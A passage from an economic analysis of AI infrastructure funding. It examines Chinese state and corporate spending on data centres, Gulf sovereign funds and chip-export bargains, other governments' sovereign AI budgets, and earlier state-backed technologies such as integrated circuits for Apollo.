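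Several cities also issue vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan of vouchers a year, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in 2025. The vouchers bring customers to local data centres, but the two programmes together equal only about 0.1% of what Chinese companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year.

Cheap power has a larger effect, though still a modest one. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Power is already cheap there. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) gives prices as low as 0.35 yuan (5.2 cents) per kilowatt-hour in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. At that price, the small data centre described earlier would pay about $14 million a year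 to run its 10,000 chips, so halving the bill would save $7 million, or 2% of the revenue it needs. Chinese chips use 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, according to the Financial Times. The discount more than covers the extra electricity but does little to make up for the chips being slower.

Procurement rules steer customers to Chinese chipmakers without any direct payment. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese chips, and to remove foreign ones if the project was less than 30% complete. Chinese products have also had a 20% price advantage in government tenders since January 2026, so officials treat a domestic bid of 100 yuan as if it were 80.

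As a result, data centres with the most state support often have the weakest chips. Chinese practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the world's best, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), and developers still train their leading models largely on foreign chips accessed through partners abroad.

The state's largest contribution is probably the electricity grid, although AI is only one reason for building it. State-owned grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, partly because power is so easy to get.

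### How much of the build-out is public?

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts that Chinese AI capex will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and reach $193 billion in 2027. Most of the increase comes from private companies. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion, and Tencent invested 53 billion yuan in the June quarter, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, doesn't publish its accounts, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the company planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026. ByteDance has since raised that plan.

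The table compares these sums with Rhodium's total. It spreads the three newest national funds over five years, and doubles the 208 billion yuan that Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu spent in the first half of 2026 to estimate their spending for the full year.

| Source of money | Yuan a year | Compared with 932 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 416 billion | 45% |
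| ByteDance, original plan | 160 billion | 17% |
| Three newest national funds | 101 billion | 11% |
| The 2 trillion yuan plan, if Beijing adopts it | 400 billion | 43% |

The four private companies therefore account for roughly 60% of the build-out. The figure is approximate because some of their capex has nothing to do with AI, while ByteDance will probably spend more than it first planned. The rest comes mainly from Huawei and three state-owned telecom companies. Rhodium's survey leaves out companies that belong to local governments, so it somewhat understates the public share. The national funds mostly pay for chipmaking, which the 932 billion yuan doesn't include.

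China's planning agency also expects about 4 trillion yuan of direct investment in computing infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). That averages 800 billion yuan a year, less than the companies in Rhodium's survey are already spending, so the projection presumably includes substantial private investment.

Public money makes up a much larger share of investment in AI chips than in AI models. Since 2023, government funds and investment platforms have provided 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, have provided another 14%, according to Huxiu. Direct government investment makes up around 30% of the total in AI cloud computing, and private investors supply most of the money for AI models. One reason is that banks can lend against servers, but not against the skills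 of a model developer's researchers.

American companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese companies in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, according to Goujon and colleagues. Rhodium's September report puts American spending in 2026 at about $800 billion, six times China's. The two reports measure spending differently, so the gap has probably narrowed less than these figures imply.

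Chinese companies also earn less from each dollar they spend. All of China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, which is 8% of this year's capex. OpenAI and Anthropic alone bring in about $105 billion, or 13% of the American total. Neither percentage includes what AI adds to advertising or cloud sales, but a profit-seeking investor would find the Chinese figure more worrying.

### The soft budget constraint

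The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea of the soft budget constraint in the 1970s to explain why state-owned factories in socialist Hungary kept making bad investments. A private shop has a hard budget constraint because it eventually has to close if it spends more than it earns. Factory managers in Hungary spent freely because they expected the state to cover their losses with subsidies, tax breaks or more loans, even if nobody had promised to.

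Suppose a company belonging to a Chinese city can build a data centre for 1 billion yuan. There is a 40% chance that it attracts customers and is worth 1.4 billion, and a 60% chance that it doesn't and is worth 300 million. On average it is worth 740 million, so nobody should build it. But if the company expects the city or a state bank to cover a share s of any loss, its expected profit in millions of yuan is

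0.4 × 400 − 0.6 × 700 × (1 − s)

Without help, the company expects to lose 260 million yuan on the data centre. If it expects others to cover 80% of any loss, it expects to gain 76 million yuan, so it builds. Any share above 62% is enough for the company to expect a profit. The data centre is still as bad an investment overall, but others would bear most of any loss.

Local officials have an extra reason to build data centres. Wang explains that they change posts every three to five years and want projects that show progress before their next review. An official can finish a data centre before changing posts and leave the debt to a successor.

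Banks often go along with this. If the bank in the example forces a sale, it has to report a loss of up to 700 million yuan. If it lends the company enough to pay the interest, the old loan still looks healthy. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* describes Chinese banks rolling over loans to unproductive local companies for this reason. In *Chine. Des centres de données vides*, Ferrario (2026) sees the same pattern in data centres, where he thinks credit follows political priorities instead of expected returns. Beijing has also helped indebted local governments directly, approving a 10 trillion yuan programme in November 2024 to replace their hidden debts with cheaper official bonds. This must have strengthened the expectation that it will help again.

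Some companies still face a hard budget constraint. A company in Sichuan borrowed against its AI chips by selling them to a leasing company and renting them back. It went bankrupt, and 15 licensed leasing companies suffered losses in the second quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu. Leasing helped finance 54% of the computing centres that developers started in the first half of the year, so more such losses are likely if rents fall.

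### The idle data centres

After ChatGPT launched, Chinese developers and local governments rushed to build data centres, proposing more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the resulting facilities stood idle or ran at 20–30% of capacity, and developers have since scrapped more than 100 projects, according to Wang.

Estimates of how much capacity is idle vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites the most striking estimate, a processor use rate below 5%, from the State Information Centre, a government research body. The figure covers ordinary processors in privately held servers, many of which do little most of the time in any country, so it is poor evidence about AI chips.

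The newest national figure is much higher. According to Radar Digital, Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's main training school, reported in November 2026 that 71.4% of racks were occupied at the end of June. A rack is a cabinet that holds servers, and it counts as occupied even if its chips are idle. If 71.4% of a data centre's racks are occupied and their chips work 35% of the time, the data centre is using only 25% of its computing power. Wang's 20–30% and the official 71.4% could therefore both be true of the same data centre.

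China is also short of AI computing power, despite the empty space in its data centres. Everlyn and colleagues explain that the industry built many of these centres for small customers who needed ordinary servers. AI developers want huge sites full of advanced chips, and ByteDance alone now occupies about a fifth of the country's data centre capacity. Study Times blamed local governments for buying mid-range or weak chips without finding out what customers needed. Those chips aren't powerful enough for large language models, so they can sit unused while AI companies compete for better ones.

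Demand has grown sharply since the building wave. China's daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. Some of the empty data centers may therefore fill up, although their old chips will still be slower than newer ones.

Beijing has repeatedly warned against duplicate construction. On 16 October 2026, President Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab, which has fewer than two million people and plans for nearly 90 data centres. According to *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲* (曾, 2026), he said his greatest worry was disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in and then scatters. He told local governments to build according to their own conditions. The planning agency has made it harder to get approval for new data centres.

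These warnings have had limited success so far. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble in July in which towns and counties were winning data centres from some large cities. Xi also praised the computing industry during his visit, which an ambitious local official could easily take as encouragement. Wang adds that overcapacity hurts investors but lowers prices, which helps Beijing spread AI through the economy. The government may therefore be less keen to stop overcapacity than Xi's speech suggests.

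### Could China keep building for a decade?

Matsuoka argues that China could fund AI regardless of profit. He describes the Western build-out as dependent on investors' confidence, and China's as "confidence-insensitive" because industrial policy finances it. In a downturn, Chinese companies could keep building and selling below cost while their Western competitors cut back. His main precedent is Huawei, which used long-term, state-backed funding to win much of the world's market for mobile network equipment.

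He is probably right about chipmaking. Beijing has funded three rounds of the Big Fund in just over ten years, each larger than the last, and launched the third after a corruption investigation into the fund's managers. US chip controls have given it even more reason to continue.

But his description doesn't fit the companies that do most of the spending on data centres. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. They pay for AI largely with revenue from online shopping, games and advertising, so weak consumer spending and price wars in those businesses leave them less to invest. Profit at Alibaba's e-commerce business fell by 44% in the last financial year, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan.

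AI is not yet replacing those profits. Chinese developers cut the price of using their models by more than 90% as they competed from 2023 to 2025. Alibaba's cloud business had a profit margin of 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 39% at Amazon's and 34% at Google's. Several companies have raised prices this year, but Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, still earns less than 1 million yuan a day from over 200 million daily users.

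In September, ByteDance was finalising a three-year loan of $29.6 billion, which the American banks Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026). The loan equals about a fifth of this year's Chinese AI capex. Forkast reports that the interest rate is 0.68 percentage points above a standard dollar benchmark, down from 0.85 points on ByteDance's 2024 loan. These terms are excellent but commercial, and ByteDance will have to repay or refinance the loan in 2029.

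Independent model developers are even more exposed. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025, and 179 billion from private investors and the stock market in the first eight months of 2026. Investors value DeepSeek at 163 times its yearly revenue, compared with about 34 times for OpenAI. Yet *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes its founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Caixin's *China's tech sector catches AI funding fever* reports that state-backed funds were among DeepSeek's potential investors this spring. Beijing might therefore keep a few favoured developers going, but Rhodium expects most state money to stay in chips.

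Even state money often comes with short deadlines. National guidance funds may have 15 or 20 years to make a return, but they pass their capital to regional funds and private managers, who often want it back in three to five years. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which requires a company to buy back the investor's stake with interest if it misses a target, such as a date for going public. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. In a crash, many start-ups would miss their targets at once and owe this money when they were least able to raise it.

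Beijing could make up for a fall in corporate AI spending. If Chinese companies cut their AI capex by a third, replacing the lost investment would cost about 311 billion yuan a year, or 0.2% of GDP. That is three times what the newest national funds could invest each year if they spread their money over five years, but a determined government could borrow it. A one-third cut by American companies would be over 0.8% of US GDP.

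China's debts make funding AI regardless of profit less attractive. The *China Bulletin* (2026) from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that total debt exceeded 300% of GDP last year and that new bank lending in the first half of 2026 was 17% lower than a year earlier. Local governments would have to fund data centres while already struggling with debts from earlier building. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's September report, thinks that in the long run a lack of finance will "be probably more decisive" than the shortage of chips, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

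In the next few years, though, chips may be the tighter limit. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make the processors for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to autumn 2025. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and Chinese companies have yet to show that they can make it in large volumes. The global memory shortage has sharply raised the revenue of CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary memory chips, which suggests that Chinese buyers are paying the higher prices too, although Matsuoka argues that domestic memory frees China from the shortage.

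### Would China be safer in a crash?

Chatham House argued in December 2025 that China was more insulated from a crash than Western competitors, though "not watertight". It reasoned that Chinese AI had more varied funding and relied on smaller, cheaper models that customers could put to practical use. In *The AI Financial Fault Line*, Cytera (2026) also thinks China's approach may do better in a downturn.

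The argument is strongest for the Chinese economy as a whole. Chinese companies' capital spending on AI equals about 0.7% of China's GDP this year, while American companies' spending on data centres equals about 2.5% of American GDP. Even in 2027, AI will account for only about 2% of all Chinese investment. A collapse in AI investment would do much less damage than the fall in China's property market did.

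Chinese AI companies have become less insulated since Chatham House made its case. Their capital spending has doubled, and several model developers now depend on the stock market. They also rely on customers abroad. Moonshot earns more than half its revenue outside China, and MiniMax earned 61% outside China in the first half of 2026. An American crash could help them if those customers switched to cheaper Chinese models, or if rented computing became cheap and the United States still let Chinese companies use it. But a global fall in AI spending would hurt them too.

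Large Chinese cloud companies still have substantial cash reserves, as Caixin's *Chinese cloud firms AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) notes, so they could keep spending for a while after investors lost interest. But the ratings agency Moody's expects several companies in both China and the US to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

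Political backing hasn't protected shareholders either. On 25 November 2026, shares in the Chinese AI chipmaker Biren fell 24.7%, and those of Hua Hong, which makes chips for other companies, fell 17.3%. It was the first trading day after Beijing announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a supporter of the city's technology industry. The asset manager KraneShares blamed part of the fall on uncertainty about Chen and part on weaker AI shares across Asia.

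## How much do Gulf funds and other governments add?

Gulf state funds and allied governments probably pay for about 4% of the world's AI investment. Their announcements total trillions of dollars, but most of that money is unspent, much of it is not for AI, and some of it is counted more than once. Gulf money matters most to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely on outside investors. In a crash, Gulf funds would probably keep many of the shares they already own, but they would be less likely to replace the new money that other investors withheld.

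### What Gulf funds have bought

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. In the Gulf, most of the money comes from oil and gas. Four state-backed investors matter most for AI:

- MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company. Its founding partners were Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, and the AI company G42.
- The Public Investment Fund (PIF) is Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund, with about $900 billion.
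- Humain is an AI company that the PIF set up in May 2025.
- The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

MGX has been the most active. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that it co-led funding rounds of $30 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI, and joined others of $65 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI. All the investors in these rounds together put in $237 billion, and MGX's own share was much smaller. Its plan to invest up to $10 billion a year, reported by 卜 in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, is a better guide to how much it adds. That would be about 1% of the $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI this year.

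Some of MGX's deals add no computing capacity. When MGX and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers, the existing buildings changed owners. But the $5 billion they have since committed to expanding the business pays for construction.

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has allocated more than $40 billion to AI-related ventures, including Humain, according to *HumAIn* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Humain announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and its AI subsidiary announced a $20 billion joint venture with the asset manager Brookfield that December.

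These investors want returns, and so far they have done well. At the closing price on 19 November, MGX's stake in Anthropic was worth about $20 billion more than MGX had paid for it, though this is a paper gain until MGX sells. The investors also want their economies to depend less on oil. According to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. The fund will therefore turn down some profitable deals.

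### Chips in exchange for investment

Gulf states also invest to get American chips and stay close to the United States, which protects them. Chip approvals and investment pledges repeatedly came at the same time.

In January 2025, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman promised Trump $600 billion of Saudi investment in the United States. In March, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised $1.4 trillion over ten years. Fortune (2025) reports that Trump asked the Saudis for another $400 billion when he visited Riyadh in May, and that he gave Humain and G42 more access to advanced chips on the same trip. Two days after the Riyadh visit, he attended the launch of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

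US officials approved chip exports to the UAE on the condition that it renew its commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the legal analysis *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026). The White House had said in May 2025 that the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

The Saudi bargain is less formal. The crown prince raised his investment pledge to almost $1 trillion during a visit to Washington in November 2025. That same week the Commerce Department let Humain and G42 each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain's 35,000 chips would cost about $2.8 billion at the price Goldman Sachs assumes for a chip and its share of a server. The pledge was roughly 350 times that amount, which suggests that the Saudis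 were also paying for protection, or that nobody expected them to invest the full sum.

In July 2026 the US moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries for export licences, citing a "close U.S.-UAE military and commercial partnership" (Federal Register, 2026). G42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, unless its ownership structure changes. Hancock reports that G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, which might secure its access for longer. Saudi Arabia doesn't have the UAE's status yet.

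The matching rule ties the UAE's investment in the United States to building in the Gulf. At the small data centre's cost of $44 million per megawatt, the full Abu Dhabi campus would cost about $220 billion, and the UAE would owe the United States roughly the same again. MGX would need more than 20 years to invest that much at $10 billion a year, so American partners and lenders would have to provide much of the money. The rule adds to investment in a boom but doesn't guarantee any in a slump, because the UAE's obligation to match would stop growing if demand for AI fell and the country stopped building.

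### What the Gulf has built

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced work on the campus's first gigawatt in May 2025. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned total, were complete by early December 2026. Completed buildings may still be short of chips, since the 35,000 that G42 could buy under the November approval would use only about half of the 200 megawatts.

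The rest of the campus may never be built on a single site. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials began planning a network of smaller, fortified sites instead after Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March.

According to Hancock, Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data centres of all kinds in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021, and had invested about $15 billion in data centres and digital infrastructure. Humain wants 1,900 megawatts for AI alone by 2030, which would cost about $84 billion at the small data centre's prices. Fortune (2025) lists agreements to use AMD's chips for 500 megawatts and Qualcomm's for another 200.

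Humain's financing so far is much smaller. In January 2026 it agreed a non-binding framework with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund for up to $1.2 billion to help develop 250 megawatts, according to Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain and the fund signed the first $667 million of loans in November. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) splits this into $373 million for power connections that could eventually serve a gigawatt and $293 million for chips that would use about 25 megawatts. At Goldman Sachs' prices, chips for 25 megawatts would cost about $670 million, so Humain would need other funding to buy even these chips.

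Much of the capacity will serve American customers. Humain plans to build 84 megawatts with Nvidia's chips, 50 of them for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If American companies cut their spending, Humain could lose that business at the same time as Nvidia and the hyperscalers lose theirs.

### Sovereign AI budgets in Europe and Asia

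Sovereign AI is a government's effort to have computing capacity or AI models under its own jurisdiction. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so other governments are starting with little.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI. That total includes money the Commission hopes private companies will invest. Only €20 billion of it was for a fund to help build AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. Separately, the EU and its member states are putting about €10 billion into supercomputers and smaller "AI factories" between 2021 and 2027.

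Japan promised at least ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) of public support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030. A good deal of it goes to Rapidus, a company trying to make advanced chips in Hokkaido, so not all of the money adds to demand for data centres. South Korea's 2026 budget includes about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI, three times as much as the year before. The country also has a 150 trillion won growth fund, half of it private money, with about 30 trillion won intended for AI.

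In March 2024 India approved 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for an AI programme, partly to rent chips to start-ups and researchers at subsidised prices. The government has spent the money slowly. It budgeted 20 billion rupees for the year to March 2026 but later cut its estimate to 8 billion.

Such plans also depend on public finances. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, because its predecessor had not set aside the money. In June 2025 it restored the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million, part of about £2 billion for AI.

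### Investment pledges in trade deals

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan promised investment in the United States in return for lower tariffs. AI is only one of the industries these deals cover.

Japan's $550 billion pledge is the largest of the three. Under a memorandum from September 2025, the US president chooses projects in areas such as chips, energy, shipbuilding and AI, and Japan then decides whether to pay. If it refuses, the United States can raise tariffs. The two countries split the income equally until Japan has received an agreed amount, after which the United States keeps 90%. A private investor would be unlikely to accept those terms. But Japan's negotiator said that only 1–2% of the total would buy shares and that state lenders would provide the rest as loans and guarantees. Those lenders are supposed to lend only when they expect repayment. The first three projects, in February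 2026, came to $36 billion. The largest was a $33 billion gas power station in Ohio, which could supply data centres.

South Korea pledged $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. It agreed to pay the other $200 billion in cash, at most $20 billion a year, because larger payments might have destabilised its currency. Taiwan's January 2026 deal includes $250 billion of investment by its companies in chips, energy and AI, along with $250 billion of government credit guarantees.

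### Announced, committed and spent

The table separates announcements from firmer commitments and from what governments have spent or built. A dash marks a figure that is missing or too uncertain to use.

| Programme | Announced | Committed | Spent or built |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE investment in the US | $1.4 trillion over ten years (March 2025) | — | — |
| Saudi investment in the US | Almost $1 trillion (November 2025) | — | — |
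| MGX's first fund | $45 billion target | $49 billion from investors (July 2026) | Stakes in 14 companies |
| UAE–US campus | 5,000 megawatts (May 2025) | 1,000 megawatts (May 2025) | 200 megawatts (December 2026) |
| Saudi infrastructure loans to Humain | $1.2 billion (January 2026) | $667 million (November 2026) | — |
| EU | €200 billion (February 2025) | €10 billion (2021–27) | — |
| Japan, at home | $65 billion (November 2024) | $8 billion (fiscal 2026 budget) | — |
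| South Korea, at home | $20 billion from the growth fund (2025) | $7 billion (2026 budget) | — |
| India | $1.25 billion (March 2024) | — | About $110 million (by March 2026) |
| UK | £2 billion (June 2025) | £750 million (June 2025) | — |
| Japanese investment in the US | $550 billion (July 2025) | $36 billion (February 2026) | — |
| South Korean investment in the US | $350 billion (July 2025) | — | — |
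| Taiwanese investment in the US | $250 billion (January 2026) | $100 billion (March 2025) | — |

Adding up a column would count some of the money more than once. Humain's $667 million comes out of the $1.2 billion framework, and the Saudi pledge of almost $1 trillion includes the earlier $600 billion. Taiwan's $250 billion includes $100 billion that the chipmaker TSMC had already promised in March 2025. France announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, of which €30–50 billion was to come from the UAE, so adding French and Emirati plans together would count that money twice.

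MGX's investment in OpenAI can appear in even more totals. It can count towards both the UAE's $1.4 trillion and OpenAI's $122 billion round. OpenAI then spends the money on computing, which helps pay for data centres that a cloud company reports as capex.

Gulf funds and other governments will together add roughly $40 billion a year, or 4% of global AI investment, if they all keep to their plans. MGX plans up to $10 billion a year, and the PIF's $40 billion comes to $8 billion a year over five years. Japan's and South Korea's budgets add a combined $15 billion. The EU's two programmes add around $6 billion if it spreads the gigafactory money over five years, and Britain and India add less than $1 billion together. The total leaves out Qatar and the trade pledges but includes a lot of chipmaking.

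### A model of investment between rival blocs

If the world splits into rival blocs, less money may cross borders to pay for AI. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this with two large economies, one ahead in AI and one behind. Companies in both produce goods with labour, ordinary equipment and AI equipment, which they can buy from abroad. They can borrow only up to a certain share of their equipment's value, and that share is smaller in the country that is behind.

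Each quarter, households that hold an amount b of foreign assets pay a cost of

κ(G)/2 × b², where κ(G) = κ₀(1 + γG)

G measures the political distance between the two countries, from 0 for close allies to 1. Friction between close allies is κ₀, and γ sets how quickly friction grows with distance. The cost depends on b², so doubling foreign holdings quadruples the cost, and households therefore bring money home when relations worsen.

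In the model, foreign money flows in when AI equipment becomes more productive. The inflow peaks at 0.85% above normal when friction is low, but at only 0.51% when friction is higher (G = 0.6). With more friction, the country also builds up less AI equipment, and the gap lasts for years. Countries that are behind in AI lose at least four times as much as the leaders. A third country on good terms with both blocs can gain by passing investment between them, although most of that gain disappears if the split becomes extreme. The UAE may struggle to play this role because its access to American chips depends on staying close to Washington.

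Toledo and Montes-Rojas chose the model's numbers to match earlier findings, such as a 30% fall in direct investment between blocs. They also cite evidence that investment in emerging economies is about four times as sensitive to political risk as investment in rich ones. This supports the general direction of the results. However, they haven't tested the model on AI investment, and their estimate of γ, 0.0513, means friction rises by less than 5% as G goes from 0 to 0.9, while the paper says friction nearly quadruples. The sizes of the predicted effects are therefore unreliable.

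The model also leaves out states that invest for strategic reasons. It can explain why a private pension fund might avoid a data centre in a rival bloc, but it can't show whether a Gulf fund would invest instead.

### Would these investors hold on through a crash?

A fund that keeps its Anthropic shares through a crash helps steady the share price but gives Anthropic no new money. A developer that spends more than it earns needs someone to buy new shares or lend to it every year.

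The 2008 financial crisis is a mixed precedent. Gulf and Asian funds put tens of billions of dollars into Western banks as the crisis began. Kuwait's fund held its $3 billion investment in Citigroup until December 2009 and sold it for $4.1 billion. Singapore's Temasek sold its shares in Bank of America near the bottom and lost billions. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority had agreed to buy Citigroup shares at more than $31 each and went to arbitration to get out of the deal when the shares were worth about $4. The banks still needed far larger rescues from their own governments.

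The closest precedent in technology is the Vision Fund, which the Japanese company SoftBank launched in 2017. The PIF put in $45 billion and Mubadala $15 billion. They stayed in the fund after the office rental company WeWork, one of its biggest investments, nearly collapsed in 2019. But they didn't join SoftBank's second fund, which SoftBank had to finance with its own money. During the pandemic crash in early 2020, the PIF bought billions of dollars' worth of American and European shares, then sold most of them within months. Gulf funds are clearly willing to buy when prices are low, but they don't necessarily hold their investments for long.

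Oil revenue probably matters more to Gulf funds than share prices do. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Saudi Arabia's central bank used up about $200 billion of its foreign reserves in a little over two years, mainly because the government needed the money at home. Saudi Arabia normally exports at least 6 million barrels of crude a day, so a price fall of $20 a barrel costs it about $44 billion a year, more than the PIF has allocated to AI in total. The UAE is safer, because the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that it needed an oil price of about $50 to balance its budget, while the Saudi government needed about $92.

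An AI crash and an oil slump could easily coincide. If falling AI investment caused a global recession, demand for oil would fall too, as it did in 2008, when the price dropped from $147 a barrel to below $40 in about five months.

Gulf funds were already short of cash in 2026, while the AI boom continued. The PIF has told its companies to draw less on state money, according to Hancock, and Humain wants to go public by 2029. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in May that an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund had sold billions of dollars of American shares. MGX raised part of its $49 billion from pension funds and other outside institutions, which expect a normal return, so it can't use their money to prop up AI companies for the sake of Abu Dhabi's foreign policy.

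Gulf states would also have less reason to invest for the sake of getting American chips after a crash, because chips would be plentiful and Nvidia would be lobbying Washington for permission to sell more of them. They would still want American protection, but they could buy aircraft or gas turbines in exchange for it instead.

Allied governments would probably keep building the data centres they had already started, since they want the capacity whatever happens to share prices. But their budgets are too small to change the total much, and a recession would strain them too.

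MGX could not sustain the leading developers by itself, even if it committed its entire fund. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in three rounds between February and May 2026. If they needed the same amount again after a crash and other investors provided only half, the shortfall would be more than twice the size of MGX's fund.

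## What happened when states backed earlier technologies regardless of returns?

Governments have often paid for a technology before anyone could profit from it, but rarely kept paying for long once returns disappointed. The United States gave up on synthetic fuel in less than six years, and it cut back its main AI programme of the 1980s before the Cold War ended. Chinese solar manufacturing kept growing through heavy losses, but many early investors lost their money. American purchases of the first integrated circuits were far more successful, mainly because private customers soon wanted them too.

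### Chips for Apollo and the Minuteman missile

An integrated circuit combines several transistors and other components on one small piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958, and a year later Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to make them without wiring each by hand. Kilby had no government funding for his invention. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, the Army, Navy and Air Force were each paying for other ways to shrink electronics, including a $26 million Army programme, but none of these produced the integrated circuit.

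Private customers were sceptical of integrated circuits at first. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using them in its new computers. The US government wanted them because a computer in a spacecraft or missile has to be small, light and very reliable, almost regardless of cost. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide Apollo to the Moon, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

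| Year | Total US sales of integrated circuits | Government purchases | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The figures for 1962 and 1964 are estimates, and other sources give somewhat lower shares for the mid-1960s. But the government's share clearly fell, even though its purchases grew almost thirtyfold.

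Chip prices fell quickly. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) reports that the Navy paid Texas Instruments $1,000 each for 64 early circuits. In 1962 Fairchild sold the Apollo designers a trial batch of 100 circuits, of a different design, for $43.50 each. Apollo then bought nearly 200,000 for its first series of computers, at an average of $20–30 each.

Large orders helped to lower prices because chipmakers learned from experience. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, cites an estimate that production costs fell by 20–30% each time the total number of chips ever made doubled. If a chip costs c₀ at first, and the cost falls by a share d with each doubling, then after n doublings it costs

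c₀ × (1 − d)ⁿ

Going from a thousand chips to a million takes about ten doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls to 11% of its starting level, and if each cuts it by 30%, to 3%. Apollo's two series of guidance computers used about a million chips in total, so the government paid for much of this early learning. It also made each supplier share its designs with a second company, in case the first couldn't deliver, which spread the knowledge further.

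The government never had to decide whether to rescue the chip industry, because commercial demand was growing. By the mid-1960s the computer maker Burroughs was planning to buy 20 million chips, and the leading suppliers were losing interest in Apollo's small, demanding orders. Ford's electronics subsidiary, Philco, made most of the chips for the later Apollo computers. Taxpayers paid high prices but got computers that worked. The companies that lost money were mostly chipmakers that couldn't keep up with their competitors, and Mowery describes ruthless competition that drove them out even as total sales soared.

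The Pentagon tried to influence the industry again in 1980, when private customers were buying most chips. Its Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme was supposed to last six years and cost a little over $200 million. It lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and still failed to meet its objectives, according to Mowery. Intel refused to take part, partly because it feared security rules would stop it from selling the resulting chips to other customers.

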